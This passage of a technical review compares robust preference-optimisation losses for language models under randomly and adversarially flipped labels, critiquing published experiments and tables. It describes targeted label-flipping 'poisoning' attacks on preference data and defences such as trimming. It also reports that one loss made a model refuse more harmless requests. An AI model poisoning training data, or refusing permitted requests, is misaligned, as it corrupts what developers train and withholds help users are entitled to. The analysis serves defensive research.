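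This win rate is a poor measure of how much of the clean preference a policy has retained, but it is more useful for comparing losses at the same flip rate. Dr. DPO beats DPO in all four columns. At 40% flips, it leads by 12.7 points in the first evaluation and 8.2 in the second. Wu and colleagues report the first lead as a 25.81% improvement, which is relative to DPO's win rate of 49.00%. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 also judged, Dr. DPO was the only variant to beat DPO on both the original and the corrupted labels.

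### The gain with no added flips

Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's lead on the original data to errors already in HH. They point out that rDPO also did best on HH when Chowdhury and colleagues assumed a flip rate of 10%. HH surely contains some errors, given how often annotators disagree, but other results in the paper suggest that they don't fully explain the lead.

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 increases plain DPO's win rate on the original labels from 54.36% to 55.40%. Replacing DPO's KL penalty with an α-divergence, another measure of distance from the reference model, gives 58.45% after tuning. This is higher than Dr. DPO's 56.67% and does not require reweighting implausible pairs.

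The size of Dr. DPO's gain on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, is also hard to attribute to label errors alone. With no added flips and a sampling temperature of 0.5, Dr. DPO wins 71.29% of comparisons and DPO wins 46.70%. On HH, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by only about five points. Errors already in TL;DR would have to lower DPO's win rate by several times as much to explain the 25-point gap.

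Another possible explanation is that Dr. DPO's larger ideal margins produce better text on some datasets. Comparing Dr. DPO with DPO at a range of β values and training lengths would help separate the two effects.

### DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 pairs, with Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. They took the true preference probability for each pair from a reward model, Eurus-7B, and adjusted it with the formula for uniform flips, where α is the flip rate. They gave DPO-PRO the resulting probability instead of the single randomly flipped label that the usual test would supply. Each pair therefore has a weakened preference, and there are no individual wrong labels to memorise.

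The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which Eurus-7B scored the policy's answer above the preferred answer in the dataset.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 |

In Kim and colleagues' results at α = 0.3, Dr. DPO does best on the measures based on the reward model, and plain DPO beats all three versions of DPO-PRO. This contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO beats the baselines on these measures at every noise level. The average reward is 754 for Dr. DPO, 729 for DPO and at most 713 for DPO-PRO. The order is the same when GPT-4o-mini compares each method's answers with those in the dataset. It preferred Dr. DPO's answers 38.8% of the time, DPO's 36.2% and DPO-PRO's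 at most 35.2%.

DPO-PRO wins only at the lowest and highest noise levels. At α = 0, the two smaller radii give the best reward scores, although GPT-4o-mini's judgments slightly favour DPO and Dr. DPO. At α = 0.6, every version of DPO-PRO beats both baselines on all three measures. But this much noise reverses the average preference, so a policy does better the less it learns from the labels, which is why the win rates at α = 0.6 rise with ρ. The comparison omits the natural benchmark, the model before any preference training.

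Dr. DPO's results are also harder to interpret because each device processed two pairs at a time, which weakens the reweighting. If 30% of labels are flipped and all margins are 2 or −2, a flipped pair in a batch of two gets on average 38% of a correct pair's weight, compared with 14% when the weights are computed over the whole dataset.

The Dr. DPO formula in Kim and colleagues' appendix has the same sign as KLDPO's. If their code follows it, the rows labelled Dr. DPO are results for a worst-case loss, including the lead at α = 0.3. With two pairs per batch and no individually wrong labels, Dr. DPO should stay fairly close to DPO with either sign, so we cannot tell from the scores which version they ran.

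### The public-health task

Kim and colleagues' second experiment concerns ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends preventive-care messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can also make a limited number of live calls each week. In the experiment, a language model receives an instruction, such as to prioritise young and low-income mothers, and writes a short formula that scores each mother. A planning algorithm then uses the scores to allocate the calls.

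The dataset has 9,500 pairs of formulas for 190 instructions, with soft scores from GPT-4o-mini's votes. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, with ρ = 0.1 for DPO-PRO, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the resulting call allocations with those from formulas in the training data.

| Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

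DPO has the highest win rate with the original scores, and DPO-PRO has the highest with noisy ones. These results are hard to take at face value, because DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubles when the training signal gets worse, and Dr. DPO's rises by 15 points.

DPO-PRO learns less than DPO from noisy scores, and its penalty also limits its learning at α = 0. If preference training were harmful here, DPO-PRO should therefore have beaten DPO at α = 0 as well, but it lost by 20 points. Chance may explain much of these results. If the researchers held out a fifth of the 190 instructions for testing, each win rate would have a standard error of about eight points.

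GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the evaluation would count any consistent bias in its judgements as correct behaviour. The task therefore tests how well GPT-4o-mini's preferences can be recovered after artificial noise is added, and does not show that the calls reach the right mothers.

### Independent tests of Dr. DPO

Researchers developing other methods have since used Dr. DPO as a baseline. They have an interest in their own method performing best, but little reason to favour Dr. DPO over DPO.

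*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) has the most convincing comparison because it tunes each baseline's hyperparameters. It trains two language models on HH and TL;DR and measures how often each policy's answers beat those of the model before preference training.

| Dataset and model | DPO, 0% flipped | DPO, 40% flipped | Dr. DPO, 0% flipped | Dr. DPO, 40% flipped |
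|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, first model | 85.4% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| HH, second model | 75.4% | 58.2% | 80.2% | 68.2% |
| TL;DR, first model | 72.2% | 56.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| TL;DR, second model | 73.9% | 54.5% | 82.9% | 70.5% |

DPO loses between 16 and 19 points, and Dr. DPO loses between 4 and 12. Dr. DPO's win rate never rises with noise here, which makes the rise on HH in the original paper look more like an accident of that evaluation. Dr. DPO's large lead on TL;DR with no added flips recurs, at 14.6 and 9.0 points.

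Dr. DPO looks less tolerant of noise in safety training, though its overall performance does not look worse. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs with safety labels from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. GPT-4.1 mini judged how often the policy's answer was safer than the dataset's preferred answer, and a classifier, MD-Judge, counted unsafe answers to risky prompts.

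| Loss | Safer answer, 0% flipped | Safer answer, 30% flipped | Unsafe answers, 0% flipped | Unsafe answers, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.23% | 41.82% | 57.14% | 69.05% |
| rDPO | 46.54% | 42.96% | 57.77% | 65.65% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.41% | 52.93% | 17.04% | 31.95% |

Dr. DPO stays far ahead of DPO at every flip rate tested, but its lead in safer answers shrinks from 13.2 to 11.1 points as more labels are flipped. If label errors were the main reason for the lead, adding more of them should have widened it.

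Results on larger models suggest that margin size explains the differences between losses. With no added flips, Llama-3-8B gave the safer answer 59% of the time after cDPO, 69% after DPO, 82.1% after rDPO and 82.5% after Dr. DPO. The losses rank in the same order on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their ideal margins also follow this order, since cDPO shrinks them relative to DPO, while rDPO and Dr. DPO enlarge them. Errors in the original safety labels would also favour rDPO and Dr. DPO, so the order does not establish the cause. Liu and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for every loss, so it is unclear whether DPO with a lower β would have matched rDPO and Dr. DPO.

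A model can also give fewer unsafe answers by refusing more often. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound risky, Llama-3.2-3B refused more often after Dr. DPO than after DPO.

Like the study by Fujisawa and colleagues, *Learning Where It Matters* found Dr. DPO competitive under random flips. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.4%, only slightly below that of the paper's proposed method.

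### KLDPO and WDPO under random flips

One independent comparison, by Yang and colleagues, includes the two worst-case losses. They trained a log-linear policy on 384-dimensional sentence embeddings rather than a full language model, using 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. They flipped 30% of the labels at random and averaged the results over ten sets of flips. For each prompt, they used 100 candidate answers to calculate the KL divergence between the policy that DPO learns from the clean labels and the policy under test, where zero means that the two match exactly.

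| Loss | 0% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 |
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 |

rDPO wins clearly, under ideal conditions: the flips are uniform and the researchers gave it the true rate. Both worst-case losses do worse than plain DPO, yet the flips hardly affect them.

The probable reason is that these policies barely moved away from the reference. At a flip rate of 30%, DPO's small margins shrink to about 40% of their clean size, so DPO stops 60% short of its clean solution, at a divergence of 0.041 from it. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a policy identical to the reference would have a divergence of about 0.041 / 0.6², or 0.11. The divergences of KLDPO and WDPO are close to this value even without flips.

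The formula for the ideal margin predicts this for KLDPO. Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.05, which makes the ideal margin less than 5% of DPO's, although they also cap each pair's weight, which weakens the effect somewhat. In this model, WDPO's gradient penalty pulls the policy towards the reference. Flipped labels do little harm to a policy that learns little from any label, so these results do not show how much harm KLDPO's extra weight on flipped pairs would do at a higher τ.

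The measure also counts every departure from clean DPO as an error, even one that users would like. This matters for Dr. DPO, whose ideal margins are larger by design. But Dr. DPO's two results are hard to reconcile, because uniform flips leave its optimum unchanged at β' = 1, the value Yang and colleagues use. If Dr. DPO matches clean DPO without flips, it should also match it with flips, given enough data and training. Sampling error or unfinished training probably accounts for some of the 0.082.

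No one appears to have published a test of KLDPO or WDPO on a full language model with randomly flipped labels. The prediction that KLDPO amplifies such labels therefore rests on its gradient and on the work of Zhai and colleagues, who observed the problem with worst-case losses in image and text classification.

### What random flips can show

One advantage of flipping labels at random is that the researchers know which labels they changed and keep everything else the same. With enough repeated runs, they can attribute the loss in performance to the flips.

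Experiments that flip labels at random start from labels that already contain errors. If 10% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random brings the total error rate to 42%, and the condition marked 0% has an error rate of 10%. The test labels usually come from the same annotators, so the experiments don't measure any bias those annotators share.

Random flips also affect obvious and difficult comparisons equally often, whereas people presumably make more mistakes on the difficult ones. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well Dr. DPO handles real labelling errors, because its loss gives a flipped label much less weight when the comparison is obvious. At β' = 1, a flipped label gets 5% of the weight of a correct label if the comparison has a margin of 3, and 82% if the margin is 0.2.

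Flipping each label with the same probability, below one half, also preserves the majority preference, so these experiments cannot show how a loss behaves when errors have reversed that preference on some comparisons.

Flipped labels also matter less at realistic rates than the results at 40% suggest. On HH, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by 1.4 points, about half of Dr. DPO's lead over DPO with no added flips.

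## Experiments with flips that depend on the comparison

A loss that discounts implausible labels works only if the policy learns the correct pattern before the wrong one. Random flips rarely prevent this, because they don't push the policy in a consistent direction. Flips that depend on the comparison can push it steadily towards the worse answers, so that the correct labels look implausible and the loss discounts them.

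### How a loss comes to discount correct labels

All pairs start training with equal weight, but in a log-linear policy a pair moves the parameters further when its answers have very different features. A minority of wrong labels can therefore determine the direction in which the parameters first move, if they fall on such pairs.

Suppose a single feature identifies the better answer in every comparison, and the policy learns one number w, which should be positive. In 70% of comparisons the answers differ by one unit of the feature, so a correct label has a margin of w. In the other 30% they differ by three units, so a correct label has a margin of 3w and a flipped one −3w. Flips occur only in this clear-cut group. The table shows the value of w that training converges to under each loss, starting from w = 0.

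| Loss | 10% of all labels flipped | 30% of all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.78 | −0.12 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | unlimited | −0.36 |
| rDPO with the true flip rate | 1.26 | −0.31 |
| TPO, label radius 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

With 10% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO and rDPO do best, much as they do under random flips. With 30% flipped, the wrong labels initially have a pull of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7 for the correct ones, and w moves in the wrong direction under every loss. As w becomes negative, the correct labels start to look implausible, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight, and its w ends up three times as far from zero as DPO's.

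The correct solution is still better by Dr. DPO's own measure. At a large positive w, the policy gives the recorded labels an average probability of 70%, compared with 51% at −0.36. But that average falls as w rises from zero to 0.36, so training that starts at zero never reaches the better solution. Starting with plain DPO would not help, because DPO also settles at a negative w.

KLDPO and TPO learn less from the labels, so they do the least damage when 30% of them are flipped and perform worst when 10% are.

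### TPO's poisoning test

Jian and Yang found a similar reversal in a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a dataset of short social-media texts. The model wrote eight completions of each opening, and a reward model scored them for fear and anger, with 80% of the weight on fear. The highest- and lowest-scoring completions became the preferred and rejected answers, so the correct label was always known.

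The researchers then flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and measured accuracy on clean test pairs. They switched off the parts of TPO that deal with user groups and prompts, leaving only its penalty on positive margins.

Under random flips, rDPO was the most accurate. TPO generally beat DPO and was close to Dr. DPO. When the flips hit the pairs with the largest gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO beat every other method at higher ones.

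Jian and Yang suggest that TPO's penalty limits overconfidence in the wrong labels. This fits the example above, where TPO keeps the margin close to zero when the wrong pattern dominates. But accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so shrinking the margins alone cannot raise it. The penalty must also have changed which comparisons influenced the shared parameters.

Jian and Yang chose every method's settings using a clean validation set, which developers with corrupted data may not have. They tried flip rates only up to 0.2 in rDPO's formula, so rDPO under-corrected when the actual rate was higher. This would have hurt its performance under random flips, but a larger correction could have made rDPO perform worse when the flips hit the clearest pairs.

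### Trimming pairs by their potential damage

Yang and colleagues propose a defence that does not depend on what the policy finds plausible. They score each pair by the size of the shift βv that a flip causes in the gradient of a log-linear policy:

s = β‖v‖.

Flipping a label reverses v, the difference between the answers' feature vectors, without changing its length, so a defender can compute the score from corrupted data. The score measures how much damage a flip would do, but the defender can't use it to tell whether a label has been flipped.

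Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them weights that fall exponentially with rank, from exp(−1/τ) for the lowest-scoring of them to exp(−K/τ) for the highest. Both methods fix the weights before training, so a policy that starts in the wrong direction cannot change them, unlike under Dr. DPO.

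The guarantee for Trim-K limits how far its gradient can be from that of DPO on the full clean dataset. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K removed scores, and δ the highest remaining score. The difference is at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term accounts for the harm from discarding data, and the second accounts for flips that survive the trimming. The bound holds for any choice of up to K flipped labels, even one made by an attacker who knows the defence.

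However, this formula never shows an advantage over plain DPO. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is no larger than the first term alone. A tighter version of the theorem replaces the first term with the actual effect of removing the pairs, but calculating that effect requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank methods.

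Dividing the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on the distance between the two policies' parameters. The curvature can be very small, so the experiments include versions with a quadratic penalty that pulls the policy towards the reference. The penalty adds curvature but also moves the policy away from the clean DPO solution.

### What trimming achieved

The main experiment used the log-linear policy and 160,000 Reddit pairs described in the previous section, again with 30% of labels flipped. One attack flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and the other flipped labels chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels, so lower is better.

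| Method | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was the best method under random flips, but here rDPO and Dr. DPO are the worst by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues give the same explanation for Dr. DPO as the example above: if the flips fall on pairs that are easy to fit, the loss favours the wrong labels. rDPO's correction assumes that flips are independent of the comparison, which is false for both attacks.

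Trim-K's result of 0.018 is a best case, because the attacker and the defender rank the pairs by the same score. The defence removes every flipped label, so the result reflects only the loss of 30% of the data. Trimming the same number of pairs from a clean dataset also gives 0.018, while Soft-Trim-K gives 0.007.

Only 42% of the targeted flips were among the highest-scoring pairs. Trim-K therefore removed about 20,000 flipped pairs and 28,000 correct ones, which lowered the flip rate from 30% to 25%. The resulting policy was still further from the clean policy than DPO's was, probably because the correct pairs Trim-K removed were among the most informative.

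The methods that did best against the targeted flips barely learned from the preferences. KLDPO, WDPO and Trim-K with the penalty all scored close to 0.11, the estimate in the previous section for a policy identical to the reference. Skipping preference training would therefore have worked about as well against this attack as the best defence. The parameter distances also suggest that the methods learned little, since the reference is about 20.2 from the clean policy and Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 away.

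Smaller tests on three datasets also suggest that most of the improvement comes from the penalty. On 6,000 of the Reddit pairs with 30% targeted flips, a simpler two-answer version of the measure was 0.110 for DPO, 0.043 for DPO with the penalty and 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty. But with only 5% flipped, the penalty doubled the distance from the clean policy, from 0.015 to 0.030. In a separate test with 20% flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing each policy with the clean one. For Trim-K without the penalty, trimming nothing was best in eight of nine runs.

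In 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs, both answers had the same feature vector, probably because the embedding model processed only 256 tokens and a long Reddit post can fill them all. Flipping the labels of those pairs has no effect. The attack on the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs was therefore more severe than its nominal rate of 30%, because it flipped 38% of the pairs that can influence the policy.

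### Estimating a reliability for each label

A third approach tries to identify and correct the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight r between 0 and 1 and uses FA-DPO's likelihood with 1 − r as the flip rate. Training could then treat any label that contradicts the model as flipped by lowering that pair's r, so RW-DPO adds a penalty on −log r, which grows as r falls.

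Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. A pair's weight r stays at 1 if the policy agrees with its label or contradicts it only mildly. Stronger contradictions lower r, and at r = ½ the label has no effect. The penalty stops growing below a certain weight, so later updates can take r to zero, which reverses the label. Dr. DPO can remove the effect of an implausible label but cannot reverse it.

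Reversal makes the starting point even more important. The likelihood is unchanged if one flips every label and replaces every r with 1 − r, so it is the same for a correct policy and for one with every preference reversed. RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit and depends on that fit to get the direction right. Luo and colleagues prove that their procedure then recovers the preference direction in a linear model, even if the flips depend on the comparison. But the proof assumes that the initial fit becomes accurate as the data grow, and they acknowledge that patterned flips can break this assumption even when they affect only a minority of labels. The theorem also does not cover the settings they use for language models.

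Any such method needs more than one label per comparison to identify flips on close calls. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip among n comparisons is possible when all true margins exceed log n by a fixed proportion. For 20,000 comparisons, log n is 9.9, and at that margin an annotator following the Bradley–Terry model would choose the lower-reward answer about once in 20,000 comparisons. If each comparison has one label and a fixed share of them have margins below some constant, the chance of finding exactly the right set of flips tends to zero as the dataset grows.

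### Simulations with known flips

Luo and colleagues simulated a linear model with three kinds of flips. Random flips and flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference were each tested at rates from 10% to 40%. The third kind affected only clear-cut comparisons, those with true margins of at least 3.5 in absolute value, at rates of 5% and 10%. The table gives the average angle between the estimated and true preference directions.

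| Method | Random flips | Feature-dependent flips | Clear-cut flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 8.6° | 8.8° | 4.5° |
| DPO | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.6° |
| rDPO | 21.9° | 33.9° | 8.4° |
| Likelihood with one flip rate | 21.4° | 32.7° | 5.3° |
| Discarding suspicious pairs | 21.9° | 33.0° | 5.4° |
| PLC-DPO | 21.6° | 33.1° | 6.4° |
| RW-DPO | 21.7° | 32.4° | 5.3° |

When flips depend on an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO performs best but closes only about 6% of the gap between DPO trained on noisy labels and DPO trained on correct ones. The policy has learned to use the irrelevant feature, so labels that follow it look reliable.

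When the flipped comparisons are clear-cut, RW-DPO closes about 80% of the gap. It flags 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. This test is easier because the flip rates are lower, but obvious mistakes are also easier to spot once the policy's preferences are roughly right.

Simpler methods do almost as well as RW-DPO. The likelihood with one flip rate for all pairs, which already gives very implausible labels little weight, matches it to within a tenth of a degree. Discarding suspicious pairs is nearly as accurate, and 95% of the pairs it discards are flipped, compared with 91% of the pairs RW-DPO flags. Estimating a separate reliability for each label therefore adds little here. All the methods had clean validation data for tuning, so the results probably overstate how well any of them would do without it.

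### How well a language model reveals wrong labels

*PLC-DPO* also tries to correct labels, but it divides each pair's weight among three categories: "clean", "flipped" and "tie". The clean part uses the DPO loss, the flipped part uses the loss for the opposite label, and the tie part discourages a large margin in either direction. Training starts with plain DPO and then phases in the correction, which is largest for pairs whose category seems clear.

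The evidence for each category is the pair's margin after subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Subtracting the average can turn a margin into evidence of a flip even when the policy agrees with the label. Suppose the policy agrees with every label, with margins of 2 on half of the pairs and 0.2 on the rest. The average is 1.1, so a margin of 0.2 is one standard deviation below it and counts as evidence of a flip. Luo and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the subtraction.

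The researchers compared the two methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. The flips were random, which should make them easier to find than patterned ones. A reward model compared each policy's answers with those of a DPO policy trained on the original labels, so 50% means it rated the two policies equally good. The last two columns show the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped labels.

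| Flip rate | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on flips | RW-DPO correction on flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would have. Luo and colleagues measured this with the final model, which may already have memorised some flips, so the corrections could have been more accurate earlier in training. RW-DPO did better than chance but flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. In the simulation, it had flagged 95% of the clear-cut flips.

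The two methods have nearly the same win rates even though one finds flipped labels much better than the other. Both also beat the comparison policy when no labels are flipped, and RW-DPO's average win rate is highest at the highest flip rate. Finding the wrong labels therefore cannot explain most of the improvement. Some other effect of the loss on the model's answers must also raise the win rates, as with Dr. DPO on HH.

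### Errors made by real annotators

In the tests above, the researchers knew which labels were wrong only when they had flipped them on purpose. Nobody knows how closely real errors resemble these flips, but random flips and flips of clear-cut comparisons could plausibly represent lapses of attention, and feature-dependent flips could represent biases. Mistakes on close calls are almost impossible to detect, but each one matters less because the answers are similar in quality.

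Preference labels are likely to have some bias, for example towards long or confidently worded answers, as *PLC-DPO* notes. If long answers win too often, a policy can learn early to favour length, and a loss that discounts implausible labels will then discount those from annotators who judged the content.

*PLC-DPO* trained three models on the original UltraFeedback labels for one epoch and compared their answers with those of DPO. On UltraFeedback prompts, Dr. DPO won 51.2%, 47.7% and 48.7% of comparisons, which is no clear advantage, whereas it had large leads on HH and TL;DR. PLC-DPO won 52.5%, 56.8% and 58.8%. The labels may contain few errors that Dr. DPO can discount, or they may contain consistent errors that it reinforces, but we can't tell which from the win rates.

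The amount of correction a method applies is not a reliable estimate of the error rate either. RW-DPO's average correction was 3% on the original labels and only 5% after Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of them.

A developer can check more directly by having careful annotators relabel a random sample, then comparing error rates by length, topic and source. In the earlier example of patterned noise, where 15% of comparisons had a flip rate of 60%, a random sample of 500 would contain about 75 comparisons from the badly affected group, and about 45 of those would have wrong labels. That would be enough to reveal the pattern if the developer compares the right groups. Relabelling only the pairs whose labels have low probability under the policy could miss the pattern, because a policy that has learned the bias assigns high probability to the wrong labels.

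## Experiments in which preferences change but labels are not wrong

Xu and colleagues designed WDPO and KLDPO for preference shift, so they add no wrong labels in their experiments. Instead, they train a policy on one standard of quality and judge it by another. This should favour KLDPO because it gives extra weight to implausible labels.

### From fear to anger

The first experiment uses the Emotion dataset, a collection of short texts labelled by emotion. Xu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 classifier to score any text between 0 and 1 on each of five emotions. A second GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on the same texts, received the first four tokens of a text and wrote two completions. A mixed reward then determined which completion was preferred:

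r = α × anger + (1 − α) × fear, with α = 0.1 during training.

Another version uses the product anger^α × fear^(1−α). After 40 epochs of training, the researchers scored each policy's writing at other values of α, so that anger gradually replaced fear as the goal.

DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, and did much worse as the weight on anger grew. The performance of WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level across the range, and both beat DPO when the test mixture shifted away from the training mixture.

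A score that stays level as α changes is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In the additive version, a policy's average score is α times its average anger plus (1 − α) times its average fear. This is a straight line in α, so the two averages determine all of it. Suppose the reference model averages 0.2 on both emotions, DPO averages 0.8 for fear and 0.05 for anger, and a more cautious policy averages 0.6 for fear and 0.15 for anger. The cautious policy overtakes DPO at α = 2/3. The reference model scores 0.2 at every α and beats both at α = 1, although it has had no preference training.

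A policy can therefore look robust because it has learnt less about fear. KLDPO's ideal margins are smaller than DPO's, which would produce this pattern. Comparing KLDPO with DPO at a larger β would show whether the reweighting has any benefit beyond shrinking the margins.

The labels may also be noisier than the design suggests. The main text describes drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry model. The mixed rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 1, and without scaling at least 27% of the labels, on average, would favour the lower-scoring text. The appendix instead describes choosing the preferred text by its score, which would produce no such labels. If the main text is right, KLDPO gave much of its extra weight to labels that favoured the lower-scoring text by chance, which look exactly like flipped labels.

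### Objectives the policy did not train on

The second set of experiments uses ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt from HelpSteer2, and an equal mixture of two ArmoRM objectives decided which one was preferred. Xu and colleagues did this for three pairs of objectives:

- truthfulness and complexity
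- helpfulness and coherence
- correctness and helpfulness.

They then scored every policy on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures after all three kinds of training.

That includes measures the policies had trained on. The third pair is correctness and helpfulness, which are both among the five tests. A method that gives up some performance on the training objective to guard against other objectives should not also win on the training objective.

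Another test varied the mixture, as in the emotion experiment. After training on equal parts honesty and complexity, WDPO and KLDPO scored higher than DPO when evaluated on either objective alone. The score is again linear in α, so a policy that scores higher at both extremes must also score higher at α = 0.5, the mixture it was trained on. These gains look more like a general improvement over this DPO run than protection against shift.

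Overtraining could be one reason. All the policies in these tests trained for four epochs, whereas in the leaderboard experiments DPO did best after two epochs on the same 1-billion-parameter model. The objectives are also probably correlated, because one reward model produces all of them. An answer that scores higher on truthfulness will often score higher on honesty too, so honesty is a fairly mild test of shift.

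### Leaderboard scores and the DPO baseline

For each HelpSteer2 prompt, the model wrote ten answers, and those with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores became a preference pair. The largest gains are on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six benchmarks. These benchmarks measure preference shift only loosely, because most of their questions have a correct answer that does not depend on preferences. They mainly show whether preference training preserved the model's abilities.

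With Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 0.62 to between 0.72 and 0.75. On the MATH benchmark, it scored between 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.03 for DPO. The score on MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning, fell from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36.

After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score is suspiciously low, below the 0.08 that both the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models scored. Further DPO training also reduced its score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four.

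Jian and Yang later trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with plain DPO for their own leaderboard tests. The table gives all scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 72–75 | 75.4 |
| MATH | 3 | 22–24 | 19.5 |
| MuSR | 44 | 34–36 | 38.0 |
| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| GPQA | 29 | 29–31 | 30.0 |
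| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

The later DPO model scores within five points of KLDPO on every benchmark. If that model fairly represents a well-trained baseline, then all of KLDPO's gain on IFEval and roughly 80% to 87% of its gain on MATH are due to comparison with a weak baseline.

The comparison is rough because Jian and Yang used prompts from UltraFeedback instead of HelpSteer2, one epoch instead of two, a learning rate ten times as high and β = 0.1 instead of 0.01. The difference in β may matter most. At β = 0.01 the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is very weak, and a policy that drifts too far can lose skills it had before. KLDPO's weighting may counteract this drift, since at τ = 0.005 it shrinks the ideal margins as much as raising β to about 2 would. Running DPO at several values of β on the HelpSteer2 data would show how much of the gain comes from the weighting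 itself.

Results for the smaller models are more mixed. At 3 billion parameters, KLDPO scored 74% on IFEval, against 55% for DPO in the same study and 61.5% for Jian and Yang's later DPO model, so a better baseline would explain about a third of the gain. But on MATH, KLDPO scored 19%, below the 21.4% for Jian and Yang's model. At 1 billion parameters, KLDPO's best IFEval score was 56%, compared with 48% and 51.3% for the two DPO models, and its MATH score was no higher than DPO's in either study.

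The fall on MuSR comes almost entirely from two of its three parts. KLDPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.40 to 0.26 on tracking where people believe objects are, and from 0.35 to between 0.24 and 0.28 on allocating people to teams. The 1-billion-parameter DPO model scored 0.26 and 0.28 on those two parts. Xu and colleagues do not explain the fall. It complicates the idea that KLDPO simply protects existing skills.

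WDPO's results were less dramatic. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised IFEval from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered MATH from 0.08 to 0.06. Jian and Yang compared it with other losses on the 1-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 28.0% over the six benchmarks, just below DPO at 28.3%. Dr. DPO had the best average, 28.95%, slightly ahead of TPO at 28.77%. These small differences give little reason to choose one of these losses over another.

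### TPO's tests of three kinds of shift

Jian and Yang tested shift more directly, again with fear and anger. They clustered the Emotion texts into six groups and trained on an uneven mix of the groups, with 80% of the reward's weight on fear. Three test sets each changed one thing. The first had equal proportions of the groups, the second replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and the third put 80% of the weight on anger. A final set combined all three changes. The table gives average preference accuracy over three training runs, in per cent. The comparison did not include KLDPO.

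| Model and loss | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
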